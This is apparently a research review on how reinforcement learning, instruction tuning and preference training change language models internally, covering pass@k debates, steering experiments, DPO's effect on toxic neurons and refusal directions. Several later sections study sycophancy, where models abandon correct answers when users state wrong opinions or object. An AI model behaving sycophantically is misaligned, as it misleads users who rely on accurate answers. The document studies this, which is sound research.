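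In models that reason about images, reinforcement learning seems to make reasoning tokens attend more to the image in middle and late layers, while early layers hardly change. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found this pattern across several training recipes. The paper averaged attention over all heads in each layer, so its results don't show whether a few heads changed a lot or many changed a little. If the models also wrote shorter answers after training, that alone would increase each image token's share of attention.

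Two studies that followed models during training found little sign of new mechanisms. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe with GRPO and examined them every 300 steps. Training neither added nor removed information about the concepts the researchers tested for, but it changed which features dominated in the middle layers. The measurements cover only the last token of the prompt, so they would miss a mechanism the model uses while writing out its reasoning.

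*Ghost Heads Across Training* patched individual heads in OLMo-3-7B at points from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Some heads strongly affected the model's most likely answer but barely changed the probabilities of its answers overall. These "ghost heads" were most prominent just after the training objective changed, then faded, but reinforcement learning did not bring them back. It made the model more reliable on its first attempt, apparently through a diffuse shift across the network rather than by reorganising individual circuits. If the effect is that widespread, disabling five or ten heads could remove only a little of it, even if training had changed all of those heads.

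## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or unlock it?

Reinforcement learning can more than double a model's score on competition mathematics, but researchers disagree about why. Some argue that the original model could already solve the problems, and that training unlocks this ability by making successful reasoning more likely. Others argue that training adds an ability, so that the trained model can carry out procedures the original could not.

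The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually with GRPO as the training method.

If reinforcement learning unlocks reasoning ability, the heads and directions that support it should already exist in the original model. Activating them without any training should then reproduce much of the gain, and the heads that join a circuit under GRPO should be existing heads that the model now uses more. If reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability, the trained model should contain some computation that the original lacks, and no simple intervention on the original should reproduce the gain.

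### How many attempts does the original model need?

The best-known case for unlocking comes from behaviour rather than from inside the model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

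A problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

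Both trends can occur together if training concentrates a model's attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid throughout.

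They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model already contained those reasoning paths. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because the measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens of a solution. If the base model gave one decisive step in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that step would raise the perplexity by only 1.4%.

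### Does a falling pass@256 rule out new ability?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that it does not. The benefit to pass@k of a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

which is practically zero at k = 256 once p reaches one in eight. Training typically samples eight answers per problem, so a problem with even one right answer probably has nothing left to contribute to pass@256. Further training on it can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. A falling total could therefore hide new successes.

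Chen and colleagues followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO, with 5.4% of problems gained and 6.3% lost. Some of these gains must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

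When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow what a model can solve. However, with no right answer to reinforce, each update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability towards alternatives the model already had. The result undermines the inference from a falling pass@256, but it fits the view that reinforcement learning unlocks existing reasoning ability at least as well as the view that it adds new ability.

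*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest behavioural case that reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability. It cites ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model did badly on. Because ProRL and similar work trained on large mixtures of problems, Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test. They wrote puzzles in which the model programs a factory to sort robots, using a programming syntax invented for the purpose. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero before training and solved all of them afterwards.

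Ordinary GRPO failed on these puzzles because it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded programs for each test case they passed. After about 100 steps, the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program, but it did so often enough for them to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

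A jump from zero to 100% could come from a new ability or from making existing steps more reliable. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the puzzle about once in 10,000 attempts, so it will almost always fail 128 times in a row. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model solves the puzzle about 90% of the time without learning any new kind of step.

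Whether reinforcement learning adds an ability depends on whether "ability" means a single step or the whole solution. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) distinguishes the two experimentally. When a model had already learned the separate skills, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the advantage from reinforcement learning persisted at large k. When supervised training had instead taught the combined task directly, the advantage disappeared by k = 32. Pass@k can show that a complete solution is new, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the individual steps are also new.

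### Sparse changes to the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The small share of changed weights does not prove that training only activates mechanisms the model already has, though it could mean that.

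However, nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the changes were not concentrated in particular heads or layers. The changes to each matrix had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions, as LoRA's are. In two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the weights that had changed the first time and obtained almost the same model, with equal or better scores. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

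Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in a number format called bfloat16, which cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a typical learning rate of 0.000003, which makes one update to that weight about 26 times too small to register. They found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value after the step. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found that the sparsity appears when the software converts this copy to bfloat16.

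Rounding does not fully explain why reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count designed for bfloat16 and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Part of the gap comes from learning rates, which developers usually set lower for reinforcement learning.

The source of the training text also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left 91% of weights unchanged. Preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Sparse updates therefore seem to indicate that the model was already likely to produce the training text, as unlocking would predict. But sparsity is weak evidence for unlocking, because a fifth of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is still 1.4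 billion numbers, easily enough to hold a new mechanism.

### Can a base model reason if something tells it when?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested unlocking more directly by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations to sort that model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then learned a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

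In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two would generate different next tokens, the autoencoder identifies the category from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. The base model thus produces the reasoning steps at times determined by the reasoning model.

The table compares three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B, on the 500 competition problems of MATH500.

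| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on a teacher's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered 11% of the gap for the distilled models. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k.

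The choice of vector matters. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering with a randomly chosen category cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

Still, the reasoning model may contribute more than timing. Its interventions could in principle encode the answer, since 30 choices among 15 categories can carry up to 117 bits and a three-digit answer needs only ten. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions cannot carry enough information to produce right answers on their own, but the number of interventions doesn't establish that. The vectors probably don't encode answers this way, though, because each one stands for a general type of step.

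Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, below the 71.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model from the same family should score higher, so the 32-billion-parameter model may have lost points by failing to stop or to state its answer properly. Chen and colleagues similarly found that base models scored higher when the grader accepted a correct answer in any of an output's answer boxes. Both training and steering could correct such problems without improving reasoning.

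The low recovery for distilled models is harder to interpret. Distillation may have created new mechanisms, or a single vector per category may be too crude to reproduce what distillation changed, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for new information inside the model instead. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions by OLMo-2-1B and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations. Across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, the probes for one type of error ranked a flawed solution above a sound one 80% to 84% of the time, with no clear trend. Training evidently did not improve this signal. But the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study would miss any earlier change, and accuracy rose by only 3.3 points after that.

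### Training with thinking switched off

Zhu and colleagues found a setting where the ability that training might unlock is already known. A Qwen3 model uses the same weights with thinking on and off. An empty thinking block in the prompt turns thinking off. The block consists of an opening and a closing marker with only a blank line between them. If training with thinking off raises accuracy, the model may have learned to reason better, or it may have started to use its thinking mode despite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues call the second possibility thinking leakage.

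Three Qwen3 models were trained by GRPO on mathematics problems with thinking off, using LoRA on every linear layer. They were then tested on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two answers per problem. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, still well below the 0.74 the original model reached with thinking on.

To measure how far the models had moved towards thinking mode, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over a fixed set of texts. Write v for the difference between the original model's averages with thinking on and off, and δ for the change that training made with thinking off. The shift is

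α = (δ · v) / |v|²

A value of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means movement by the full difference between the modes.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards thinking mode (α) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| Words such as "wait" per answer | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
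| Original accuracy with thinking on | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

All three models came to resemble their own thinking modes, and the largest did so most strongly. But the 8B model's activations also moved about as far in other directions (0.58 times the length of v), so α describes only part of what training changed. The resemblance could also arise if a model learned a new way to reason that happened to look like the old one. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the weights, the activations and the heads.

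### Scaling the update and exchanging a subspace

If W₀ is the original weights and ΔW the change from training, the researchers could exaggerate the change without further training by using

W = W₀ + cΔW

The table shows the results for the 8B model with thinking off.

| Scale c | Accuracy | Answers with a closing marker | Answers finished within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0% | 100% |
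| 1.5 | 0.57 | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 51% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 54% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 41% | 34% |

The most telling detail is that the scaled models wrote closing markers with thinking off, even though the prompt had already closed the thinking block and the reward did not depend on the marker. The original model never wrote one in 1,260 answers. The scaled models wrote it at a median of 91% of the way through their answers, close to the 92% seen in thinking mode. It is hard to see why a newly learned way of reasoning would include this marker.

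Accuracy approached the thinking-mode score of 0.74 but never passed it. That ceiling is weaker evidence, because many answers at high values of c exceeded the 32,768-token limit. A model that had learned something new might have stopped improving for the same reason.

For the activations, Zhu and colleagues used only the original model to find eight directions at each layer that best separate the two modes. They then patched activations from one model into the other as it wrote, but replaced only the part that lies along those directions:

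new h = h + QQᵀ(h_other − h)

The columns of Q are the eight directions. As controls, the researchers used the eight directions along which the original model's activations vary most, and eight random ones. Training had raised the number of right answers from 34 to 74 out of 180.

| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
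| Thinking | 75% | 50% |
| Highest variance | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

Restoring the original values along the thinking directions removed 30 of the 40 additional right answers, while the high-variance control removed nine. If we treat the 180 answers as independent, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. In the reverse test, the thinking directions transferred 20 answers and the control ten, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors.

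The removal shows that the gain depends on the model being in something like its thinking state. By itself, it doesn't show that the model had the reasoning ability before reinforcement learning, because a method learned during that training might also need long answers and depend on the same directions. The exchange shortened the trained model's answers from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. The transfer is more direct evidence of unlocking, since the original model solved more problems with its own weights, but that result is less certain.

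A simpler intervention gives similar support. Adding v-like thinking activations to one layer of the original model raised its accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60, with one answer per problem. At half that strength, the model used about as many words of reflection as the trained model but its accuracy was only 0.29, so training did more than make the model write "wait" more often.

### The heads that read the empty block

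The empty block can affect the original model's answer only through attention, so some heads must carry the signal that thinking is off. In each model, about 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads gave it 10% or more.

Using attention knockout, the researchers stopped chosen heads in the original model from reading the block and measured the shift towards thinking mode.

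| Heads that could not read the block (Qwen3-8B) | α |
|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 |
| A random 5% | 0.03 |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.59 |
| A random 1% | 0.00 |

Blocking the top 5% of heads also moved the model's next-token predictions 72% of the way to those of thinking mode. A few dozen heads are therefore mostly responsible for keeping thinking off, at least on these fixed texts.

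Zhu and colleagues tested whether training acted through the same heads by copying head outputs from the trained model into the original, one head at a time. Copying L18H19 alone produced 44% of the shift that training had caused, and also 44% on 60 texts that had not been used to select the head. This head gives 25% of its attention to the empty block. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend most to the block. Three heads chosen at random would include an average of 0.1 heads from that group.

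Attention alone would not have identified L18H19. Another head, L4H23, gives the block 64% of its attention but is not among the three heads with the largest effects. The effects of single heads also overlap, and they add up to 250% of the shift.

More than 99% of the shift came from the original output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks acting on changed inputs, so the training may not have rewritten these heads' outputs directly. Zhu and colleagues caution that any small update to a large network would probably show this pattern. The model retained about 64% of its gain when they kept only the changes to queries, keys, values and the MLP matrices that feed the output matrices, and about 25% when they kept only the changes to the output matrices.

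### Why GRPO favours this route

The reward depended on the final answer, not on whether the model seemed to be thinking. To find the source of the training pressure, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 256 training questions and divided the answers into groups of five. They then scored each answer by how much more likely it was under the original model with thinking on than with thinking off.

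GRPO gives the largest advantage to a right answer that is the only one in its group.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Right answers more thinking-like than a typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8% |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3% |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8% |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5% |

The last column gives the chance that a right answer scores higher than an answer drawn at random from the whole sample. Groups with only one right answer tend to come from hard questions, where right answers resemble thinking mode more. GRPO therefore rewards thinking-like answers most heavily, although the reward has no term for this resemblance.

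Question difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and within these groups, right answers were also more thinking-like than wrong ones, by an average of 3.0 percentile points. The difference is small, but training acts on it at every step.

One GRPO update on these answers raised α by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, α fell by 0.0022, and when they reinforced every answer equally, it rose by only 0.0006. The increase therefore depends on which answers GRPO rewards. An update this small could still matter over many steps. If every step had the same effect, 67 steps would give a shift of 0.50, close to the 0.56 that the 8B model reached after that many, though real steps need not be equal.

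### How far the result extends

The head experiments measured shifts in activations, not accuracy. Copying L18H19 produced 44% of the shift, but nobody has shown that it produces any of the improvement in accuracy. The subspace experiment did measure accuracy, but only in the 8B model. It used 90 problems with two answers each, so its shares are approximate, and the 75% has a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points.

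Hybrid models are also an especially favourable case for unlocking. Earlier training had already given Qwen3 a thinking mode that solved 74% of the problems, and only a few tokens in the prompt suppressed it. Reactivating that mode was probably the easiest way to increase reward during GRPO training. A base model has no such mode to reactivate, and the experiment cannot show how Qwen3 acquired the mode in the first place.

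A harder test would use problems that the original model fails in both modes, such as Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. If exchanging the thinking directions still removed most of the gain on these problems, but transferring them to the original model recovered none of it, the new skill would require thinking mode but not come from it.

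## How do instruction and safety training show up in attention heads?

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a request for a recipe with more requests. It also has no particular tendency to decline harmful requests or avoid insults. Developers change this with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on requests paired with good responses, and with preference training. Researchers have traced one resulting behaviour, agreeing with a user who is wrong, to particular heads. Researchers studying toxic language have mostly looked at MLP blocks, and it is still unclear how much of the change depends on attention heads.

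### Instruction verbs in the lower layers

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, looked for signs of instruction tuning in the weights of individual heads. They compared LLaMA with Vicuna, and Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. A head computes an attention score by multiplying matching entries of the query and the key and adding the products. For each entry, they found the 100 words whose embeddings give the highest query values and the 100 that give the highest key values. They paired words from the two lists, kept only pairs that tend to occur in similar texts, and described each head by its most frequent pairs.

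They then looked for pairs containing any of 45 instruction verbs, such as "write" and "classify", and used 3,000 common verbs as a control. The table shows the average share of heads that gained pairs with a verb, out of those whose number of pairs changed. A share of 50% means that as many heads gained pairs as lost them.

| Layers | LLaMA, instruction verbs | LLaMA, common verbs | Mistral, instruction verbs | Mistral, common verbs |
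|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| 9–16 | 62.3% | 50.7% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| 17–24 | 52.2% | 50.9% | 66.9% | 53.0% |
| 25–32 | 43.5% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 52.1% |

Instruction verbs differed significantly from common verbs only in the first eight layers (p = 0.005 for LLaMA and 0.011 for Mistral). A strict correction for eight comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006, which only the LLaMA result meets. But the same layers stand out in two separately trained model families, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

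The method also suits those layers best. It multiplies a head's weights by word embeddings, but the input to heads in later layers contains much more than embeddings, so these heads could respond to instructions in ways that their word pairs don't show. Wu and colleagues did not disable or patch any heads, so it is also unclear whether the new pairs help the model follow instructions.

A second analysis used gradients to estimate how much each word of the prompt affects each word of the response. Instruction words affected more of the response in Vicuna than in LLaMA. In Vicuna, they also affected more of the response when the response followed the instruction than when it didn't (average scores of 1.23 and 0.89 on one of three datasets). But each model was scored on its own responses, so the difference between the models may partly be due to differences in what they wrote.

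### Where does the instruction signal come from?

Later work supports the emphasis on early layers but suggests that heads play a smaller part there. Sun and colleagues used weight patching to trace the change from training mostly to early MLP neurons, with heads in the middle layers passing the signal on. As a further check, they used their scores to decide how to merge several specialised models, and this method had the best average performance of those they compared.

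The two studies may disagree because they examined different weights. Training could make a head attend to instruction verbs by changing its key matrix, which Sun and colleagues did not copy between models. Wu and colleagues used both the query and key matrices, so their method could detect such a change.

Instruction tuning may also connect instructions to heads that already perform the task. Base models can often do a task after seeing a few examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies heads whose outputs literally describe the task, and finds that models use the same heads whether the prompt gives instructions or examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) finds only partial overlap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where some heads represent the task only for instructions and others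 only for examples. A next step would be to check whether the base model already uses the shared heads when given examples.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that base models already have much of what they need to follow instructions. *Instruction following without instruction tuning* found that training a model on responses alone, without the instructions, is enough to make it follow instructions. Training it on a narrow set of requests, such as requests for poems, also makes it follow very different ones. *URIAL* compared the next-token probabilities of base and tuned models, such as Llama-2 and its chat version, and found that most of the changes affected stylistic tokens, such as transitional words.

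If a model can learn to follow instructions from responses alone, the extra instruction-verb pairs may be a by-product of training on prompts that contain those verbs. Applying Wu and colleagues' measure to a model trained only on responses would test this.

### How preference training reduces toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208. To find out how, they treated each MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

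MLP output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the fixed vector that neuron i writes, and mᵢ is its activation, which depends on how well the residual stream x matches the neuron's key kᵢ. Some neurons write vectors that make insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer of the original model lowered the model's toxicity to 0.305, so the vectors influence the output.

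DPO barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model, including those of the attention heads, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons became less active because the residual stream had shifted away from their keys. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model kept its toxic components but learned to bypass them.

They traced the shift to small changes in many earlier MLP neurons, most of which were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. If the activation is −0.1 and training moves the neuron's vector by −0.02 in some direction, its output moves by +0.002 in that direction. A thousand such neurons would move the residual stream by 2.

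This differs from the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in the later layers of their small models. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model, which encourages many small changes instead of a few large ones.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) confirmed that DPO makes small, widespread changes, but found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains little of the drop in toxicity. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, which aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they come from a different classifier.

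| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Four groups of neurons together include every neuron whose change moved the model away from toxicity, which is slightly more than half of all MLP neurons. Some of these neurons now promote toxic language less, and others suppress it more. Together, the four groups reproduce 85% to 121% of the effect.

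These percentages don't measure the attention heads' share of the reduction, which could be larger than it appears. Yang and colleagues left out the neurons that DPO had moved towards toxicity. Suppose the helpful neurons account for 120% of the reduction and the omitted ones cancel 50 percentage points of that. If effects add up, the MLP blocks account for 70%, and heads could supply the remaining 30%. Heads may also contribute by changing what later neurons receive, and patching would count that contribution as the neurons'.

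Neither study patched attention heads separately. Most of the effect may well pass through MLP blocks. To test this, researchers would have to patch all the MLP blocks at once, and then all the heads at once.

### What carries over from the base model?

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in base models and their tuned versions. They worked mainly with the residual stream, so their results describe the information available to heads rather than what any one head does.

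To locate knowledge, the researchers patched activations between true and false statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and mapped the tokens and layers where this changed the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruction-tuned maps correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. These correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because the researchers set everything in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them. Patching the base model's activations into the tuned model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They infer that the tuned model still uses the old representations of facts but has also developed new ones.

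The direction that separates true from false statements carried over even more clearly from the base model to the instruction-tuned Llama. On six datasets, a classifier built from the base model's direction was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate on the tuned model than one built from the tuned model's own direction. This fits with the work of Li, Patel and colleagues, who trained probes on individual heads in the original LLaMA and found information about truth before any instruction tuning.

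Refusal seemed to change more. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The base model's direction had little in common with those of the tuned models. They then used each direction to make models refuse harmless requests, and the results varied more than their conclusion of limited transfer implies. The base direction made an SFT version of Llama refuse 85% of the harmless requests, but Meta's own instruction-tuned version refused only 8%. The SFT version's direction made Meta's version refuse 98%, although different organisations had trained the two.

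The method may partly explain why the base direction transferred poorly. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages must mostly reflect the content of the requests. In a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, the same subtraction also captures refusal. The low similarity therefore doesn't show that training built a refusal mechanism from nothing.

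To study confidence, the researchers compared entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. Base and tuned models had largely the same ones, so these neurons don't seem to explain why tuned models are more confident. However, the comparison covered only ten neurons per model, all in the last MLP block.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is often blamed on preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy includes two behaviours with different origins. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 models across five families, from base versions to finished assistants.

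In one test, the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". A model switches only if the suggestion outweighs its original preference, so the researchers measured the two separately:

lead = log P(model's answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

If a suggestion pushes a model with a strength of 2, a model whose answer leads its second choice by 3 keeps that answer, and a model with a lead of 1 switches. Post-training multiplied models' typical lead by between 2 and 20, so a tuned model can switch less often than its base model even when the suggestion pushes it just as hard.

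Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than others, for example to a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons for each pair of base and finished models on each of four datasets, both models favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the sources' influence was priming, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

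In the other test, the model answered first, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three base models abandoned 20% or fewer of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. Fine-tuned assistants abandoned more than half of their low-certainty answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-certainty answers.

Preference training was not the only cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often after SFT, and DPO made it give in less often. In OLMo-2, the model gave in more often after each training stage.

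The base models may have seemed resistant to challenges because their first answer was already in the conversation, so induction heads or other copying heads could have made them repeat it. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge a conflicting result: in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers when challenged.

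### Heads that carry the user's opinion

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible for sycophancy in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion.

A head can affect a sycophantic answer because it passes along information about the user's opinion or because it helps produce any answer. The researchers compared three prompts to distinguish these roles.

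| Prompt | Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D, which is correct |
| Opinion | The user says the answer is B | B, which is wrong |
| Swapped labels | The correct option is now labelled B | B, which is correct |

One altered prompt contains an opinion and the other swaps the answer labels. Both change the model's answer from D to B. In Llama, patching the last token's residual stream from the plain prompt into the opinion prompt began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The same patch into the swapped-label prompt had no effect until layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

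Patching individual heads gave similar results. The effects of heads from layer 17 onwards had a correlation of 0.85 between the two comparisons, as we would expect if these heads retrieve whatever answer the model is going to give. Some earlier heads had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Probes could decode the user's suggestion from these "opinion heads" but could not decode the correct answer well.

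Disabling a few opinion heads in Llama removed most of its sycophancy and hardly affected its accuracy on plain prompts. Chen and colleagues used these same two outcomes to choose the order in which to disable the heads, so the result will look somewhat too good unless they used different questions for choosing and testing. The same general mechanism appeared in Mistral and Gemma, but the opinion was spread over more heads in those models.

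The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same on general-knowledge questions without lettered options. The heads also carried opinions that described an answer without using any of its words. The priming effect therefore probably doesn't explain these heads, though it may explain part of the change in the models' answers.

When the user objected without proposing an alternative, a different set of heads made the original answer less likely and a new one more likely. This fits well with the two origins that Yao and colleagues found. The heads that respond to stated opinions probably existed in the base models, which already deferred to suggestions, while post-training may have created or strengthened the response to bare objections. Gupta and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the mechanism for stated opinions predates post-training,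 since about 200 ordinary training examples were enough to make a base model follow hints in the chat format.

Chen and colleagues studied only tuned models, so the link to training remains a hypothesis. The heads that respond to objections may have existed before tuning. GPT-2 small, which has had no instruction tuning, has heads that lower the logit of a word that appeared earlier, and instruction tuning strengthened a similar head in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching the objection heads from a tuned model into its base model would show whether they are enough to make the base model change its answer when a user objects.

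Probes alone cannot show what an attention head does. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* selected the 32 heads in Gemma-3 where a probe detected sycophancy most accurately. While the model wrote its second answer, these heads attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, whereas the 32 heads with the lowest probe accuracy spread their attention more evenly. The later part contains the user's objection, so any head that attends to it probably carries information about the disagreement, whether or not the model's answer depends on that information.

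### Few heads or many?

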